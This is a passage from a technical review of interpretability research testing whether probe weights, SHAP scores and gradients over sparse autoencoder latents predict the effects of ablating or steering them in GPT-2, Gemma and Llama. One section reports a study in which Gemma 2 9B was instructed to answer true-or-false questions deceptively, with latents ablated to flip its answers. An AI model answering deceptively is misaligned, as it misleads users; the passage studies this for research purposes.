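Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, adding numbers and giving a word's last letter. They measured the output as the log-probability of the right answer, in standard deviations within each task. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted to all of a task's prompts mostly picked up differences between answers and lengths.

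They selected latents with FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for correlations between latents. The first row below shows results for steering, and the other rows show results for ablating one latent at a time.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median first-order effect, as a share of the probe's coefficient | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Gradient predicts the right sign | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
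| Probe predicts the right sign | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error of the gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error of the probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

The probe's coefficients therefore typically overestimated the first-order effect by a factor of 20 to 35. Noisy estimates can't explain this. In 20,000 simulations where the true coefficient equalled the first-order effect and the estimates differed only because of noise, the median ratio of effect to coefficient was never as small as the observed one.

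The sign results make the probe look worse than it is, because a prediction of exactly zero counts as a wrong sign. The probe used only the last token's activation, and many latents fired only on earlier tokens, such as the name of a country. Ablating one of these latents leaves the last token's activation at that layer unchanged, so the probe predicts zero effect. The gradient indicated a non-negligible effect for 548 of the 756 latent-task combinations. In 213 of those 548, the probe predicted zero effect for this reason.

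A fairer comparison leaves out the cases in which either prediction was negligible. In the remaining 331 combinations, the probe and the gradient agreed on the sign in 217, or about two thirds. That is better than chance, but hardly reliable enough to predict whether suppressing a latent will raise or lower an answer's probability. Even where they agreed on the sign, the probe overstated the effect by a factor of about 7 to 11.

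Averaging over all tokens of the prompt, as some pooling methods do, reduced the share of latents for which the probe implied no change to 2% or less. But the first-order effect was still only about 6% to 30% of what the probe implied, and in three of the four models the two differed in sign at least as often as before.

### How far the gradient can be trusted

The gradient predicted effects best when the interventions were very small. For each task, Guo and colleagues took the ten latents with the largest probe coefficients and steered by a quarter of a standard deviation. The gradient predicted the result almost perfectly and was closer than the probe in all 380 cases. But these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a first-order approximation should work at that scale.

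The gradient predicts the effects of larger steering steps less accurately. For steps as large as a latent's highest observed activation, its prediction was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected latents. At five times that distance, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. The gradient's prediction was still closer than the probe's in at least 95% of cases, but neither is a substitute for running a strong intervention and measuring its effect.

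The gradient also becomes less accurate at identifying the most influential latent as steering steps get larger. Guo and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and task, checking whether the latent that the gradient ranked first was the one with the strongest response to steering. It was in all 28 when the step was one standard deviation, in 16 when the step was as large as the highest activation, and in 5 when it was five times larger. Choosing a latent at random would succeed in about 3. Ranking latents by the probe's coefficient never did better than chance.

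Guo and colleagues tested the way many builders choose latents for a classifier. They selected sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and ablated them on others. Sets selected by gradient changed the answer's log-probability more than sets selected by correlation or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than sets selected by the difference between class averages, the rule Kantamneni and colleagues used, in 24 combinations. They had larger effects than sets selected by FDFI in 23, but that advantage was too uneven across tasks to rule out chance. Evidence from activations alone can therefore produce a useful shortlist, but it can't be used to predict how large each effect will be.

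### From single probes to classifiers

Unlike the classifiers that people usually want to explain, each probe in these experiments took one latent as input and predicted the language model's own output instead of a human label.

Adding more latents can reduce the omitted-variable term, because the classifier can then separate the contributions of latents that usually fire together. But the classifier still leaves out whatever the SAE failed to capture, and pooling discards most information about where each latent fired. A latent's weight also depends on the classifier's other inputs. When Guo and colleagues added a latent's projections at other tokens to their probe, the latent's coefficient for the last token changed sign in 108 of 361 cases, although the language model's response to steering did not depend on which probe they fitted.

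The non-identification argument is stronger when the classifier is trained on human labels, because its training data then contain no record of the language model's output. The weight of the "praise" latent also isn't a prediction about the probability of any word the language model might write, so one can compare only the signs and rankings of weights and intervention effects, not their sizes.

A weight can still point to a latent that matters. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a raw-activation probe that separates true from false statements in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The model had instructions to answer deceptively, with "True" or "False". Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of answers, so this probe had found something the model uses. They then split the direction into SAE latents and ablated sets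 of 16:

| How they chose the 16 latents | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output, counting activation | 17.6% |
| High in both the alignment and the gradient rankings | 12.1% |
| Decoder direction best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest average gradient | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

Alignment with the probe, which acts as the weight here, did poorly because it doesn't account for whether a latent ever fires. Taking activation into account nearly tripled the effect. This result supports using scores like $\beta_i h_i$ rather than weights alone, at least when the classifier's overall direction already affects the model.

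The weak result for gradients doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by the size of the gradient alone, without multiplying it by the activation that an ablation removes, so their ranking could include latents that the model is sensitive to but that are nearly always off. They also ignored the gradient's sign, so the effects of different latents in a set could cancel.

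The study covers one task at one layer. In a test on 800 statements, ablating 16 latents from the combined ranking changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell, so the ablation did not restore honesty. The result shows that the latents influenced which word the model chose, but not that they implement deception.

### Clear descriptions, weak effects

Latents that respond to a single word should be the easiest to explain, since there is little doubt about their descriptions. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated such latents and measured the logit of the corresponding word. The logit fell significantly more than under control ablations in 178 of the 208 layers tested.

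However, most of the effects were small. For latents that respond to ordinary nouns, the logit fell by 0.06 on average, and only 13% of these latents changed it by more than 0.1. Latents for numbers had a larger average effect of 0.52. A latent can therefore have a statistically reliable effect and still hardly matter to the output.

The effect also depended on the SAE. After each ablation, Cho and colleagues checked whether the word kept roughly its previous rank in a readout of the same layer, which would suggest that other latents carry the same information. For Gemma 3 1B, it did for 91% of latents from one family of SAEs and 68% from another. A third family reached 96% to 98%, but those SAEs were for other language models, which may explain the difference. Repeating an explanation with a second SAE therefore requires repeating the ablations too.

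Descriptions based on a latent's output predict its effect better. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the language model uses to score its next word. This gives the words that the latent directly promotes, without using any example texts. One latent promoted "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". They found that about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 models had top words with similar spellings and meanings.

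Ablating a qualifying latent changed the logit of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For comparison latents without a coherent set of top words, the median was 0.02 to 0.13. These effects are much larger than those Cho and colleagues found, partly because Liu and Deng tested each latent on the prompt that activated it most, while Cho and colleagues averaged over everywhere it fired. The method covers only direct effects on the next word, and a latent that changes where the model attends may promote no recognisable word.

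### Effects that change with the context

A latent can matter without having the same effect in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the logits of all words in the vocabulary changed. These changes rarely pointed in the same direction, as they would if the latent always promoted the same words.

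Latents involved in recalling a city's country usually had effects spread over several directions. Latents active in copying and rule-following tasks had even less consistent effects. This makes sense for a latent that helps to copy an earlier word, since the word to promote is different in every prompt. Its effect on the right answer could be quite consistent even though its effect on any fixed word is not. An analyst who measures only the logit of a fixed word such as "wonderful" could miss a latent that the model depends on.

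Some of these latents were important in combination. In one task, Gemma 2 2B had to work out from examples which label went with which trigger words. Hoang and colleagues selected nine latents solely for being active on at least 90% of the examples. Ablating all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other latents with similar activity left it at about 94%. Selecting latents by activation can therefore find an important set, but this experiment doesn't show that each latent in the set is important.

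Classifier weights can also fail completely to predict the effect of an intervention. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that ablating the top 50 latents in a small recurrent network that solves puzzles had no more effect than ablating 50 random ones.

### Finding concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues think that critics have mostly tested SAEs on the wrong task. Many good methods can detect or promote a concept that someone has already named. They cite a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model towards a chosen concept better than raising an SAE latent did. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are more useful when a researcher does not yet know which concepts matter, as when asking which features of a headline predict how many people will click on it.

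This is a good defence of using latents to study texts, because a latent can point to a concept that predicts clicks even if the language model does not use that latent. It also fits the steering results. Wu and colleagues steered with the latent that best predicted whether the concept was present, and Guo and colleagues show why such a latent may have little effect.

But Peng and colleagues also count explaining a language model's outputs among the successes, including work on the concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. Explaining an output takes more than discovering these concepts, because a latent that is active during addition may take part in the calculation or may merely reflect that the prompt contains numbers. The analyst can use activations to find candidate latents, estimate their effects with a backward pass, and then ablate the most promising ones,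 matching the strength of the intervention and the kind of prompt to those the explanation is about.

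## A direct test: SHAP scores against interventions in GPT-2

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed published a direct test of whether SHAP scores for latents predict the effects of intervening on the language model. They believe it is the first systematic test, and no replication or reply seems to have appeared by early December. It is a good template because it compares several scores with several interventions and controls for some subtle errors. But parts of the design determine the results in advance, which matters to anyone planning a similar test.

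### The set-up

The texts come from SST-2, the collection of film-review excerpts that Enkhbayar also used. Xie and Al-Moubayed randomly divided its 67,349 labelled training texts into three sets. They trained classifiers on 47,144, used 10,102 to choose settings and measure accuracy, and kept 10,103 for computing scores and intervening. They ran each text through GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and used an SAE with 32,768 latents to encode the layer-7 activations at the last token.

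They trained two classifiers to predict the human label, positive or negative. The first is an L1-penalised logistic regression on all latents, with an accuracy of 0.761. The second is a neural network with 32 hidden units and an accuracy of 0.735. Its inputs are the 116 latents that have a nonzero weight in the regression and fire in at least 5% of the validation texts. They added the network because SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input give identical scores on a linear classifier.

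To measure a latent's effect on GPT-2, they either ablated it or steered with it. Steering raised each latent in proportion to its usual activation when it fires. They recorded how much each edit changed the readout, which is the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" as the next word. The comparison run also passed the activations through the SAE, but without an edit, so that the SAE's reconstruction error wouldn't count as an effect of the latent.

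### Importance and direction

Xie and Al-Moubayed compare scores with effects in two ways. In the importance test, they ignore signs and measure whether latents with larger scores have larger effects. In the direction test, they keep the signs and measure whether latents with positive scores push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" and those with negative scores push it towards "awful". Both tests use rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

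Scores can pass the importance test but fail the direction test. Suppose three latents have scores of 3, 1 and −2, and steering with them changes the readout by −0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. The importance correlation is 1 and the direction correlation is −1. Importance is enough for choosing which latents to investigate, but someone who wants to suppress a latent to make the output more positive also needs the direction to be right.

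The main results come from steering at the last token with each of the 116 latents. The scores are averages over 2,000 texts, and an asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Score | Importance, regression | Direction, regression | Importance, network | Direction, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26* | −0.05 | 0.28* | −0.05 |
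| Gradient times input | 0.26* | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.41* | −0.01 | none |

For the network, "weight" means the overall size of a latent's connections to the hidden units, which has no sign.

The methods' scores agreed with one another much better than they agreed with the effects of interventions in GPT-2. On the network, the correlation between the sizes of the scores was 0.80 for integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 for integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and gradient times input. The size of the weights had a correlation of at most 0.04 with any of these scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no substitute for an intervention. Their data support this conclusion, whatever one thinks of the rest of the design.

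The paper reports that four of the eight tests on the regression were significant. Three of those are the importance test for SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, which are the same score. So two of four distinct tests were significant, as the discussion section correctly says. Counting the same test three times doesn't change whether the SHAP result is significant after correction in this case, but it makes the evidence look broader than it is.

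The most encouraging result in the table is the rank correlation of 0.41 between the regression's weights and the effects of steering. Steering at every token gave a similar value, 0.36. If weights and effects were both normally distributed around zero, a rank correlation of 0.41 would mean that they share a sign for about 64% of latents. That is close to the two thirds that Guo and colleagues found for their single-latent probes after leaving out negligible predictions. The sign of a weight is therefore some evidence of the direction of a latent's effect on GPT-2, but not enough to rely on for any particular latent.

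### Why the averaged score has an arbitrary sign

It is odd that the weights predict direction while SHAP does not, because the regression's SHAP scores are built from the same weights. The cause is the signed average, which multiplies each weight by the difference between two estimates of the same mean:

$$\Phi_i = \beta_i\,(\bar h_i - r_i)$$

Here $\bar h_i$ comes from the 2,000 evaluated texts and $r_i$ from the 100 reference texts. If the latent's activation has variance $\sigma_i^2$ and the texts are independent, the difference has variance

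$$\sigma_i^2\left(\frac{1}{2000}+\frac{1}{100}\right) = 0.0105\,\sigma_i^2$$

and about 95% of that comes from the small reference sample. We can therefore write

$$\Phi_i \approx 0.10\;\beta_i\,\sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a chance quantity with mean 0 and variance 1.

The praise latent from the earlier example has a weight of 2 and fires in 30% of reviews, always with an activation of 1. If it fires in 27 of the 100 reference texts and in 30% of the evaluated ones, its averaged score is +0.06. If it fires in 33 of the reference texts, its score is −0.06. Both counts are well within sampling variation. The latent raises the classifier's output every time it fires, but the sign of its averaged score is close to random.

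This makes the direction test for averaged SHAP scores uninformative. Even if the weights predicted GPT-2's responses perfectly, multiplying each weight by a random sign would give an expected correlation of about zero. A correlation near the observed −0.05 is therefore expected whether or not SHAP is faithful.

The neural network has the same problem. A Shapley value averages the changes in the classifier's output over every order of switching latents from the reference to the text. Running the same orders backwards, from text to reference, reverses every change. So if texts and references come from the same collection, each positive score has an equally likely negative counterpart, and the expected average is zero for any classifier. The Deep SHAP shortcut that Xie and Al-Moubayed used has the same symmetry in a network with one hidden layer. Averages of integrated gradients and gradient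 times input need not cancel completely on a curved function, but they also include the chance difference between the two samples. All three methods used the same two samples, so some of their agreement probably comes from this shared noise.

Using more reference texts would make the averaged scores smaller without making their signs more meaningful. This differs from the usual problem with small reference samples. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured that problem in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, using a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew the reference patients 100 times. When they increased the sample from 100 patients to 1,000, the variance of the scores' sizes fell by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable, and the rankings became steadier. But they ranked variables by the absolute size of the scores, which does not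 average to zero.

The SHAP software also uses absolute values by default. The documentation for its *bar plot* defines a feature's overall importance as its mean absolute score, which for the praise latent is 0.84, fourteen times the ±0.06 above. An average of the signed scores can still show direction if it includes only the texts in which the latent fires. The latent's mean activation in those texts is almost certain to exceed its mean in the reference sample, so on a linear classifier the average has the same sign as the weight. Computed this way, SHAP scores should do about as well on the direction test as the weights did.

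The importance results are harder to interpret. The size of $\Phi_i$ contains information in $|\beta_i|\sigma_i$ and noise in $|\varepsilon_i|$, so a mean absolute score might have had a higher correlation with effects than the 0.26 in the table. However, latents with large activations tend to have a large $\sigma_i$, and Xie and Al-Moubayed also steered harder with those latents. Larger scores would then coincide with larger effects even if the classifier's weights were irrelevant to GPT-2. The weights alone, which exclude activation scale, had an importance correlation of only 0.10. Ranking the latents by $\sigma_i$ would show how much of the 0.26 comes from scale.

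### One text against the average

Averaging can hide what a latent does in a particular text, so Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested scores for single texts. For each of 100 texts, they took the 20 latents with the largest SHAP scores for that text and the 20 with the largest averaged scores. They ablated each of these latents and calculated how well each kind of score predicted the effects in that text.

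This comparison favours the single-text score simply because that score reflects which latents are on in the text. Latents with large averaged scores are usually off in any given text, and ablating a latent that is off changes nothing. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore repeated the comparison with only the active latents. The table shows the correlations averaged over the 100 texts.

| Test | All candidates: single-text | All candidates: averaged | Active only: single-text | Active only: averaged |
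|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, regression | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Importance, network | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction, regression | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Direction, network | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The single-text score predicted importance better in all 100 texts without the control, but adding the control removed this advantage for the regression and reversed it for the network. Any study that ranks latents for one input and then ablates them needs this control, because a ranking that only separates active latents from inactive ones would otherwise look like an accurate account of the language model.

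The control could be stricter, because the effect of removing an active latent depends on how active it is. A single-text SHAP score also grows with activation, so the two may correlate because of activation strength alone. In another check on all candidates, Xie and Al-Moubayed controlled statistically for activation, and correlations of 0.18 for the regression and 0.15 for the network remained. Single-text scores therefore seem to add a little information beyond the activations.

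The classifier reads the last token, while Xie and Al-Moubayed describe their ablations as covering every token. Ablating a latent that is off at the last token can therefore still change the readout if the latent fired earlier in the text.

They conclude that single-text scores carry information about direction that averaging destroys. This is true of their signed average, for the reason given above, but the single-text correlations are weak, at 0.14 and 0.09. The negative correlations for averaged scores, down to −0.44, may not mean that averaging generally gets the direction wrong. The same 100 reference texts helped to fix the sign of every averaged score, and those signs stayed the same for all 100 evaluated texts. If most of the signs came out wrong by chance, the same error would appear in every text. The tiny p-values in the paper show that the difference is consistent across texts,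 but not that it would recur with new reference texts.

The choice of candidates also makes the two rankings look more opposed than they are. A latent enters the set only if it ranks high on at least one of two lists, so any latent that ranks low on one must rank high on the other.

### Inserted and deleted words

A low correlation between scores and effects could mean that the scores are unfaithful or that the experiment is too noisy to detect faithfulness. To distinguish these possibilities, Xie and Al-Moubayed made pairs of texts with a known difference in sentiment. For insertions, they took texts with no words from a list of sentiment words and added "it was" followed by a listed word and a full stop. For deletions, they took texts with exactly one listed word and removed it. They made 100 pairs of each kind.

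They then tested whether large scores identify the latents whose activation the edit had changed, compared with randomly chosen latents. An AUROC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 is perfect.

| Edit | Readout moved the expected way | Single-text SHAP | Averaged SHAP | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word inserted | 70% | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Sentiment word deleted | 77% | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

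Xie and Al-Moubayed also ablated latents in the edited texts to measure how much each one contributed to the edit's effect. Single-text SHAP scores correlated with these contributions at 0.54 for insertions and 0.25 for deletions. They infer that importance scores detect the presence of a latent's influence better than its absence. They suggest that a deletion changes many latents, each by too little to detect.

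The two kinds of edit also differ in position. The inserted clause always comes at the end of the text, where the classifier takes its input, and it usually changes the last token. A deleted word can be anywhere, and deleting it affects the last token only through GPT-2's attention to earlier words. The experiment therefore compares changes near the classifier's token with changes that are often far from it.

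Scoring the edited text also puts deletions at a disadvantage. When a latent is off, its score on the regression is $-\beta_i r_i$ in every text. A latent that the deletion switched off therefore gets the same score as it would in a text that never contained the word, so we can't use the score to identify what the edit changed. Ablating that latent in the edited text also has no effect at that token. Scoring the original text, which contains the word, would be fairer.

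Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly rejected using the original text as the reference. That would give the deleted word's latents large scores, but each score would be proportional to the change in activation, so the test would only confirm which latents had changed.

The success with insertions is also less impressive than it looks, because the averaged score did exactly as well as the single-text score, even though it is the same for every text and contains no information about the inserted word. Both scores may favour latents that fire often. Adding a clause is more likely to change these than randomly chosen latents, which are mostly off. Ranking latents by how often they fire would test this.

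A better pair would replace "wonderful" with "awful" in the same position. The two texts would have the same length and structure, and each could serve as the insertion or the deletion.

### Human labels and GPT-2's next word

The classifiers predict whether a person labelled a text as positive, while the interventions measure whether GPT-2 gives "wonderful" a higher probability than "awful" as the next word. These can differ even if GPT-2 captures the review's meaning perfectly, because praise isn't always followed by more praise. The labels also do not record GPT-2's output, so Guo and colleagues' non-identification argument applies.

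The edited pairs show roughly how noisy the readout is. The readout did not move in the expected direction in 23% of deletions and 30% of insertions, although each edit had removed or added an openly positive or negative word. An intervention on a single latent is a much smaller change. Using only one pair of words adds noise, because a latent can affect either word for reasons unrelated to sentiment. For example, a latent that promotes words beginning with a vowel would favour "awful".

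The texts make this worse. Xie and Al-Moubayed describe SST-2 as single-sentence reviews, but *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (2019) counts only 6,920 whole sentences in the two-class training set, so about nine tenths of its 67,349 texts must be phrases cut from longer sentences. Neither "wonderful" nor "awful" is a natural next word after a phrase such as "a gripping thriller".

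A random split of phrases also puts parts of the same sentence in both the training and test sets. The classifier may be trained on "a gripping thriller" and tested on "is a gripping thriller", so its accuracy on new sentences is probably below 0.761. This overlap matters less for the interventions, which do not depend on the labels.

GPT-2 has a representation of sentiment that affects what it writes. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 Small completes invented reviews that end with "Conclusion: This movie is". Nine attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, collect sentiment from the adjective and the verb. Some of this information passes through the word "movie", which has no sentiment of its own. So the weak correlations in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study do not mean that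 GPT-2 lacks a representation of sentiment.

Tigges and colleagues also took more care over the readout. When they tested real review phrases, they added "Overall the movie was very" before comparing "good" with "bad". In another experiment on these phrases, they kept only those that the language model classified correctly, which removed 17%. Their results suggest that reading only the last token is a limitation too. Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of a language model's above-chance accuracy on review phrases, and removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. A classifier that uses only the last token cannot assign importance to sentiment stored at an earlier comma.

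Xie and Al-Moubayed also checked whether their task was so simple that spotting sentiment words would solve it. A classifier that used only listed sentiment words reached 0.629 accuracy, well below 0.761. The top 20 latents had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the presence of such words. The accuracy gap is reasonable evidence that the latents contain more than the word list. The correlation is weaker evidence because it counts positive and negative words together, so a latent that responds only to praise would correlate poorly. They also chose the top 20 by averaged score, and chance strongly affected that ranking.

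### Samples of 20 latents

Before testing all 116 latents, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested random samples of 20. With 20 latents, a rank correlation has to exceed roughly 0.45 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.26, a test on 20 latents would detect it only about one time in five, compared with about four in five for a test on all 116.

Results varied widely between the small samples. For the network, the importance correlation of SHAP was −0.30 in one random sample of 20, 0.47 for the 20 latents with the largest SHAP scores, and 0.77 for those with the most positive scores. Across all 116 latents, under the same steering at every token, it was 0.21. Someone who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that SHAP fails, works moderately or works very well.

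They repeated the random sampling ten times, and none of the 80 tests on the regression or the 70 on the network remained significant after correction. They take this as a sign that the findings depend on which latents are sampled. But each test had only a one-in-five chance of detecting a real effect, even before the correction for 80 tests, so we would expect these results even if the effects were real.

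The average results over the ten samples are close to those for the full set. For the regression's SHAP scores, the average importance correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.24 for all 116 latents. For the direction of the weights, the figures were 0.32 and 0.36. All ten samples came from the same 116 latents and used the same reference texts, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. It does show that repeated small samples add nothing beyond testing the whole set once.

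### What a stronger replication would change

A replication most needs a positive control, a score that should predict the interventions if the experiment works. The obvious candidate is the gradient of GPT-2's own readout with respect to each latent. It worked well in Guo and colleagues' ablations, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses similar gradient estimates to find latents that affect a language model's output. If the gradient predicted Xie and Al-Moubayed's steering effects almost perfectly while SHAP reached 0.26, the low figure would reflect SHAP's failure on this classifier. If the gradient also did poorly, the steering steps would be too large for a linear estimate or the measurements too noisy.

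The classifier's prediction should also match the intervention. If steering raises latent $i$ by $\alpha_i$, the regression's logit changes by exactly $\beta_i\alpha_i$, so that is the natural number to compare with GPT-2's response. Xie and Al-Moubayed instead compared the response with $\beta_i$, which ignores $\alpha_i$, and with $\Phi_i$, which replaces $\alpha_i$ with sampling noise. For ablation, the matching prediction is $-\beta_i h_i$, averaged over the same texts and taken at the same token. The mean absolute SHAP score could reasonably be added as a measure of importance. Redrawing the reference texts many times would show how much its ranking depends on them.

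The replication could use whole sentences, add a suffix that invites a judgement, and average the readout over several words. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, uses eight positive and eight negative words to measure sentiment in GPT-2 Small. The replication should keep all phrases from one sentence in the same split of the data, and measure each latent's effect separately on two halves of the texts. If the two sets of effects correlate at only 0.5, no score is likely to predict either set well.

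A replication should test a wider range of latents. The 116 latents all had a weight in the regression and fired often, but latents with a strong influence on GPT-2's output might meet neither condition. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) compares two properties of latents in the Gemma 2 models. One is how well the words a latent promotes match the text that activates it, and the other is how well they match its effect on what the model writes. Latents that score high on the second are much better for steering than those that score high on the first, which are relatively ineffective even when they look relevant to the concept. A replication should include latents chosen for their effect on the output, along with random ones. It should also report effects in logits, because a perfect rank correlation is possible even if no latent changes the output noticeably.

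Tiwari and colleagues already meet several of these conditions in their study of true and false statements. They measured the language model's own answer and checked that every ablated run still gave a valid one. They compared latents that rank high for both the probe and the model's gradient with latents that rank high only for the probe, and with random latents. Across five repetitions, ablating the shared latents flipped 10.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.9% for the probe-only latents and 1.0% for random ones. When they chose the latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The shared latents still had the largest effect, but their advantage over the probe-only latents was smaller on new statements, which is a good reason to keep a separate set for the final test.

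The most informative change would be to train two classifiers on the same latents and texts, one to predict the human labels and the other to predict GPT-2's readout. If the second classifier's scores predicted the effects of the interventions much better, most of the failure would come from using human labels to explain GPT-2. If both sets of scores predicted the effects equally badly, the problem would be inferring effects from correlations.

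## Tests on wrong answers and on fine-tuned text classifiers

The classifiers in two other studies, unlike those in the GPT-2 test, predict targets that depend on the language model's own output. One predicts whether the model will get a multiple-choice question wrong, and the other predicts the labels that a fine-tuned language model gives to texts. Intervening on latents hardly ever changed the answers in the first study but often changed the labels in the second.

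### Predicting wrong answers

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3 on questions from eight datasets, covering subjects such as common sense, medicine and popular misconceptions. They presented each question in three prompt templates and four answer orders, because language models often change their answers when only the format changes. The smaller model answered 44% of the questions correctly and the larger one 59%.

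Multiple choice makes the model's preference easy to measure. The margin is

$$m = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $z_{\text{right}}$ is the logit of the correct answer's letter and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit among the other letters. The model answers correctly when $m$ is positive.

L1-penalised logistic regressions on up to 1,000 latents from the last token of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. Averages for individual datasets ranged from 0.63 on a fact-checking dataset to 0.87 on HaluEval, where the model chooses between a supported answer and an invented one. AUROC was lower with latents from the text of the question (0.57) or from the answer options (0.66).

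### Screening out formatting

A latent can predict errors because it responds to the format of the prompt. If a model does badly when the correct answer is D, for example, a latent that fires when D is correct will help to predict errors. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore gave each latent four scores:

- *Option letter*: how far the latent's activation depends on which letter is correct, comparing different answer orders of the same question in the same template.
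- *Prompt template*: how far it depends on the template, comparing the same question with its answers in the same order.
- *Answer order*: how much of its variance remains unexplained by the question and template.
- *Text properties*: its strongest association with features such as length, vocabulary or question category.

They converted each score to a percentile among the latents tested in the same setting, and rejected a latent if any of its four percentiles exceeded 0.80. They also required each latent to fire on at least 100 prompts in one setting and to predict errors in at least two datasets, mostly in the same direction. Only 2,205 of 81,304 candidates passed.

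As they point out, this screen is relative, so a high percentile does not give the probability that formatting has contaminated the latent. If the four percentiles were independent, $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, of latents would fail it in any one setting, even if formatting barely affected any of them.

The template score also favours rare latents, because it understates how much they depend on the template. The score is the share of variance explained by the template after subtracting each question's average activation. Suppose a latent fires on a tenth of questions, always at the same strength, and only when the option labels are in parentheses. Its score is 0.1. If it fires on one question in a thousand, its score is 0.001, although it depends just as completely on the template.

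A more basic problem is that formatting may cause the error. Nourbakhsh and colleagues list bias towards surface forms among the possible reasons for wrong answers. If a model answers wrongly because it is biased towards the letter A, a latent that tracks the letter A belongs in the explanation, but the screen will probably remove it. The screen is suitable for finding latents related to knowledge or uncertainty, but not for ruling out formatting as an explanation.

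### Intervening on the latents that passed

Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose 55 of the 300 best-ranked latents because their decoder directions were strongly aligned with the difference between the correct and the wrong letter. They edited one latent at a time, on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. They tried five edits on each prompt: setting the latent to zero or to its mean, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. As a control, they made the same edits to random latents that were active on the test prompts.

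| Where they intervened | Latents | Average size of margin change | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options | Selected | 0.187 | 0.189% |
| Question and options | Random | 0.146 | 0.058% |
| Final token | Selected | 0.154 | 0.159% |
| Final token | Random | 0.237 | 0.347% |

In the question and options, the selected latents had larger effects than the random ones and corrected about three times as many wrong answers. Both differences were statistically distinguishable from zero, but the effects were small. A margin change of 0.187 alters the odds between the two letters by only about a fifth. The selected latents corrected 35 wrong answers but made 36 correct answers wrong.

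The selected latents' advantage in corrections is much smaller when each combination of a latent and a prompt is counted once. Their 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations, because several edits of the same latent often corrected the same answer. The random latents' 8 corrections came from 8 combinations. Counted this way, the correction rates are about 0.38% for the selected latents and 0.29% for the random ones. The selected latents' corrections were still less sensitive to the exact edit.

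The difference in margin changes is also uncertain. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for edit size and other ways the two groups differed, the difference remained clear for the answer options, but not for the question or for the two combined.

At the final token, the random latents moved the margin more than the selected ones, even though the classifiers predicted errors better from this token than from the question or options. The screen may partly explain this. The model is about to produce a letter at this token, so latents that track letters are likely to have strong effects there, and the screen tends to remove them.

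The effects were also inconsistent in direction. Among the selected latents, increases and decreases in the margin cancelled out, so the average change was close to zero. A selected latent's effect was not detectably more consistent in direction across templates and answer orders than a random latent's. Stronger steering produced larger changes on average, but the change grew steadily with strength in only 52% of cases.

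Each of these edits changes only one latent, so flips are unlikely if many latents share the relevant information. Tiwari and colleagues flipped far more answers by ablating 16 latents together. The multiple-choice results therefore count against explanations that name one latent as the cause of an error, but not against those that name a larger group.

### A detector that claims to find causes

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested a method that makes stronger claims. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a classifier to detect false statements by Gemma 2 9B. They first looked for the layers where latent activations on false answers move furthest from the average for true ones, and settled on layers 23 to 35. They then ranked latents by

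$$C_i = f_i\; d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}})$$

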